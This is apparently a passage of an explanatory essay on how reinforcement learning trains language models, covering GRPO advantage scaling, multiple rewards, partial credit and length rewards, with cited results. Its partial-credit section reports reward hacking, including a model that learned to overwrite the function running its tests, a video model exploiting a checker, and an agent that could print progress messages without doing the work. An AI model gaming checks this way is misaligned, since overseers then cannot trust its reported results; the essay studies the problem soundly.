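They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. They froze all of these and trained as few as 13 new ones. Each new parameter controls the size of a fixed, partly random adjustment applied to many of the frozen ones at once. They trained on 7,500 school word problems from a collection called GSM8K. Before training, the model solved 76% of the test problems.

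| Training method | 13 new parameters | 120 new parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail rewards | 91% | 95% |
| Imitating solutions | 83% | 84% |

The model went through the problems three times and wrote four answers to each, so it received 90,000 scores, which could carry up to 90,000 bits. Whatever it learned from them is stored in thirteen parameters, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits), about as much space as 26 letters of text.

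The size of the improvement depends on how researchers measure the starting point. In another table in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, a baseline taken from earlier work, and the model scores 91.8% after training 13 parameters on a wider set of problems. Some of the gain from 76% may therefore come from presenting answers in the form the checker accepts. On six tests, most of them harder, training 13 parameters raised average accuracy from 40% to 50%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55%.

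Twenty-six bytes seem too few to hold the methods for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Two of their other results fit this theory. Larger models needed fewer new parameters, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in their earlier training. The comparison with imitation is less conclusive, because the model imitated solutions that were not its own. A model that imitated its own correct answers might also need to change very little.

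A few hundred bits are too few to describe a detailed new set of values, but more than enough to select among goals a model can already represent. Choosing between "solve the task" and "satisfy the grader" takes only 1 bit. Low-capacity training can therefore change a model's behaviour a lot while still depending heavily on what the model learned in earlier training. Similarly, the robot's initial tendencies determined whether it came to pursue rubbish or red objects.

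### Grading on a curve

A common way to train on such scores is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives each answer an *advantage*,

A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the answer's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for that question. Training then works much like REINFORCE, with A in place of the reward. If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

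GRPO scores each answer only relative to the others in its group. In a group of two, scores of 0 and 1 become −1 and 1, and so do scores of 0.49 and 0.51. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) states that for such a pair, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. Range adaptation has a similar effect when it scores the better of two restaurants as 1 and the worse as 0.

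GRPO doesn't store a value for each answer, so it can't compare a canteen's old score with a harbour restaurant's new one. A similar reversal is still possible because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Suppose a model has to choose between a terse style and a full one. On 60% of questions, terse answers score 0.51 and full ones 0.49. On the other 40%, terse answers score 0 and full ones 1. Full answers average 0.69 overall and terse ones 0.31. After the division, however, both differences are the same size, so the model learns to be terse because terse answers score higher on more questions.

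*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports a measured effect of the division on what a model ends up preferring. The reward included a bonus for varied answers. With four answers per group, the researchers calculated that the model would settle on a probability of 0.875 for one answer without the division and 0.686 with it. When they trained Qwen3.5-9B with the division, it settled at 0.695. The effect doesn't grow or shrink steadily with group size, and in several of the paper's other tests the division made little difference.

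The group's average replaces the learned value that other methods use as the expected reward. The model may still contain such estimates. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that they could predict whether a model's answer would be correct, before it had written anything, from less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. Zeroing the 1% of neurons they chose in a single early layer cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75% to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they chose may just have been unusually active.

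### Hard questions and silent groups

With pass-or-fail scores, the division has an exact effect, which Bay and Yearick (2026) derive in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Suppose k of G answers pass. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ, and correct answers make up k/G of the group. Their combined push is therefore

(k/G)(1 − k/G)/σ = σ²/σ = σ

and the wrong answers contribute an equal push in the other direction. Without the division, the push would be σ².

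| Answers that pass, out of 8 | Push with division | Push without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With the division, a question with one pass or seven passes counts for 66% as much as an evenly split one, and without it, 44% as much. Such a question moves the model less than an evenly split one does, even though the one answer that differs from the rest gets an advantage of 2.6 or −2.6. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the formula "shouts loudest" about questions that are almost decided, which is true of that one answer but not of the question as a whole.

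Without the division, training raises the average pass rate p. With the division and large groups, training in effect raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which gives more weight to changes in p near 0 and 1. By this measure, raising the pass rate on one question from 5% to 10% slightly outweighs a fall from 50% to 41% on another. This might suit developers who want a model that solves a few very hard problems, but not those who want the highest average accuracy.

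A 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Bay and Yearick compared the two methods in a simulation of 6,000 problems. The hardest quarter of the problems reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Each problem had its own adjustable pass rate, so improving one could never harm another. The simulation therefore can't show how much the extra weight on hard problems would lower pass rates on others in a real language model.

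Small groups reduce this extra attention. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), training tends to underrate correct answers to hard questions because it learns only from groups that contain both a pass and a fail. If a question's true pass rate is 1%, any group of eight with a pass has a pass rate of at least 12.5%, so the question looks easier than it is. A lone correct answer in such a group gets an advantage of 2.6, although the true pass rate would give it 9.9.

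Bay and Yearick calculated the combined effect for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with pass rates measured on a Llama model. Without the division, very easy and very hard problems contribute 14% of the total push. The division would raise their share to 25% with very large groups, but it raised it only to 17% in their simulation with groups of eight.

When all the answers in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. At a pass rate of 1%, this happens to 92% of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick put the figure at 44% for Big-Math. Even groups of 64 would leave 17% of the problems without a signal. DAPO, another 2025 method, discards these groups and samples others. It was the fastest method in the simulation, but needed 3.5 times as many answers.

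### Several rewards at once

Developers often want answers that are correct, in the right format and short, so they add together separate rewards for each quality. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that GRPO loses information when it uses this total. Suppose correctness and format are worth 1 point each. If two answers in a group score totals of 0 and 1, they get the same advantages as two answers that score 0 and 2, even though only the second group contains an answer that succeeded at both.

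*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that when rewards are added first, the advantages depend only on the totals and so contain no information about how an answer traded one reward against another. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reward with the largest scale can dominate, and that conflicting rewards can magnify noise. For example, if a correct but long answer scores 1 + 0 and a wrong but short one scores 0 + 0.99, the difference of 0.01 becomes a full-sized advantage.

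Liu and colleagues propose rescaling each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. They trained a small Qwen model to call software tools and compared three methods over five runs each.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Each reward rescaled separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |

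The complete failure on format shows that leaving out the division can do harm. One possible reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. With the division, differences in format produce a full-sized update whenever the answers tie on correctness.

Rescaling each reward separately creates its own distortion, because it magnifies whichever reward varies least. Suppose half of 16 answers are correct and all but one have the right format. After rescaling, the answer with the wrong format gets −3.9 for format, while any answer gets only 1 for being correct or −1 for being wrong. If the answer with the wrong format is correct, it scores well below a wrong answer in the right format, although each earned 1 point in total before rescaling. The better results in Liu and colleagues' experiments therefore don't mean that the method preserves the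 trade-off the designer intended.

### Partial credit

A model that almost never succeeds will fail on every answer in most groups, so we'd expect it to learn little from pass-or-fail rewards. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*. They used GRPO, with groups of 16, to train a model that generates videos of puzzles being solved. The puzzles were mazes, FlowFree (joining pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid) and Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets). The table shows the two puzzles for which they report results with pass-or-fail rewards.

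| Puzzle | Success before | After 1,000 steps of pass-or-fail reward | After training with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

At the initial success rates, 16 scores carry up to 14.8 bits of information for a maze and 2.6 for a FlowFree puzzle. If all FlowFree puzzles were equally hard, about two thirds of the groups of 16 would contain no success. The true share is probably higher, since successes tend to cluster in the easier puzzles. Partial credit for connected paths, filled squares and unchanged dots gave the model something to learn from before it could solve whole puzzles. Partial credit had no advantage on mazes, which the model already solved often.

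The model also learned to exploit the checker when Zhu and colleagues removed a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. It produced implausible patterns that satisfied parts of the check.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that partial credit made little difference to reward hacking. Some developers expect it to reduce hacking, on the theory that closer supervision leaves less room for it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that ran the tests. In one version, the model earned the correctness reward only if its code passed every test. In the other, the reward was proportional to the number of tests passed. Hacking took over slightly later with partial credit, but the delay was not statistically significant, and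 the final level of hacking was almost the same.

The first 50 hacks did get smaller advantages with partial credit, because the other answers in their groups scored higher. For example, if one of eight answers hacks the tests and the other seven score 0, the hack's advantage is 2.6. If the other seven score between 0 and 0.8, averaging 0.4, for partly working code, the hack's advantage might be about 1.5. This weakens the initial push towards hacking, but the hack still gets the highest possible reward, so nothing in the reward discourages a model that keeps finding it.

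Partial credit can also give a model new ways to hack the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes an agent that writes programs to train other models. A program that fails completely gets −10, plus 0.1 for each expected message it prints, such as one confirming that it has loaded the data. A separate copy of the model adds the code that prints these messages. If the agent being trained wrote that code, it could learn to print the messages without doing the work they report.

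Group rescaling can make a small credit count as much as a full one. If seven of eight answers get 0 and the last gets 0.2 for running without an error, its advantage is 2.6, the same as a lone correct answer would get. The push towards code that merely runs is therefore strongest on problems the model can't yet solve, which are also where partial credit is most useful. On problems it sometimes solves, the same credit matters much less, because the group then includes a full pass for comparison.

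### Bounded scores and length limits

Unlike pass-or-fail scores, a reward model's scores may have no maximum. A designer can keep a score s between 0 and 1 by passing it through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−s). Scores of 4 and 6, for instance, become 0.982 and 0.998. The language model then gains little by raising an already high score, which is useful if very high scores mostly reflect the reward model's mistakes.

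GRPO can undo the effect of the bound. If a group contains only those two high-scoring answers, their advantages are −1 and 1 with or without the bound. If the group also contains a third answer that scores 0, the advantages of the two high-scoring answers differ by only 0.07 with the bound, compared with 0.80 without it. So the bound restrains the model when some answers in the group are poor, but stops once all of them score highly, which is when the designer most needs it.

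A reward for meeting a length limit is another kind of bounded reward. Liu and colleagues gave their models 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The length reward is a single step, like the best happiness signal in Rayo and Becker's model, so a model earns nothing by cutting an answer from 12,000 tokens to 5,000, or from 3,900 to 500.

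The table gives results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. "Separate" means that Liu and colleagues rescaled the two rewards separately.

| Model | Measure | Before | GRPO | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
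| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Accuracy on AIME fell for all three models, even though training also rewarded correct answers. On most of the other tests, it held steady or rose. The test allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens and gave no reward for short ones, but the models still kept to the old limit. They had learned to be brief even where it made them less accurate. The length reward may not be the only cause, because training also cut off every answer at 8,000 tokens.

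The models learned the easier goal first. In the smallest one, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Reducing the length reward to three quarters or half of its original weight barely changed how often the 7B model went over the length limit. Giving the length point only to correct answers worked better. With this rule and separate rescaling, the 7B model solved 57.7% of the AIME problems, more than before training, and went over the limit on 12.3% of its answers.

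GRPO can also affect the length of answers when length isn't rewarded. The original version averages each answer's training signal over its tokens, so a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens is penalized only a quarter as much per token as one of 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less. Dr. GRPO removes this averaging too. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that doing so makes the training signal roughly 1,000 to 30,000 times as large, while leaving out the division by σ shrinks it by up to about a factor of 3 in groups of eight. Researchers who compare these methods without adjusting the learning rate may be measuring the effect of larger steps instead of a better reward.

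### Relative values in language models

Researchers have also given language models transfer tests like those for people. In one of the first, *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (January 2024), Hayes, Yax and Palminteri had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B learn about pairs of options and then take a transfer test without feedback. They reported that both models showed the human bias towards options that had been the best in their original pairs. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) extended the tests to five tasks and four models, and a journal later published it as *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*.

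The models in Hayes and colleagues' experiment learned from their prompts, without changing their parameters. Every prompt included a complete record of past payoffs, so the model could have worked out the average for each option. The bias must therefore come from how the models used those numbers, not from a reward signal too limited to convey the amounts. Perhaps they had learned from human writing to think in terms of winners and losers. This weakens the case for inferring a limited reward signal in people from the same pattern of choices. The models are several generations old, so current ones may behave differently.

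*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested how language models choose between two options, using 200 runs of 100 choices for each condition. When both options were equally rewarding, the models turned a slight preference for one position in the list into a habit of always choosing it. When one option was more rewarding, they mostly stuck with their choice, seldom rechecked the other option and collected less reward than a perfect player would. The experiment did not test whether the models value options relative to their context.

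Wang and colleagues fitted Rescorla and Wagner's learning rule to these choices. In the best fit, learning was slow, and tiny differences in stored value made a choice nearly certain. In a transfer test, a model like this could strongly prefer one of two almost equally good options. That preference might look like a distorted value, as a habit can in people.
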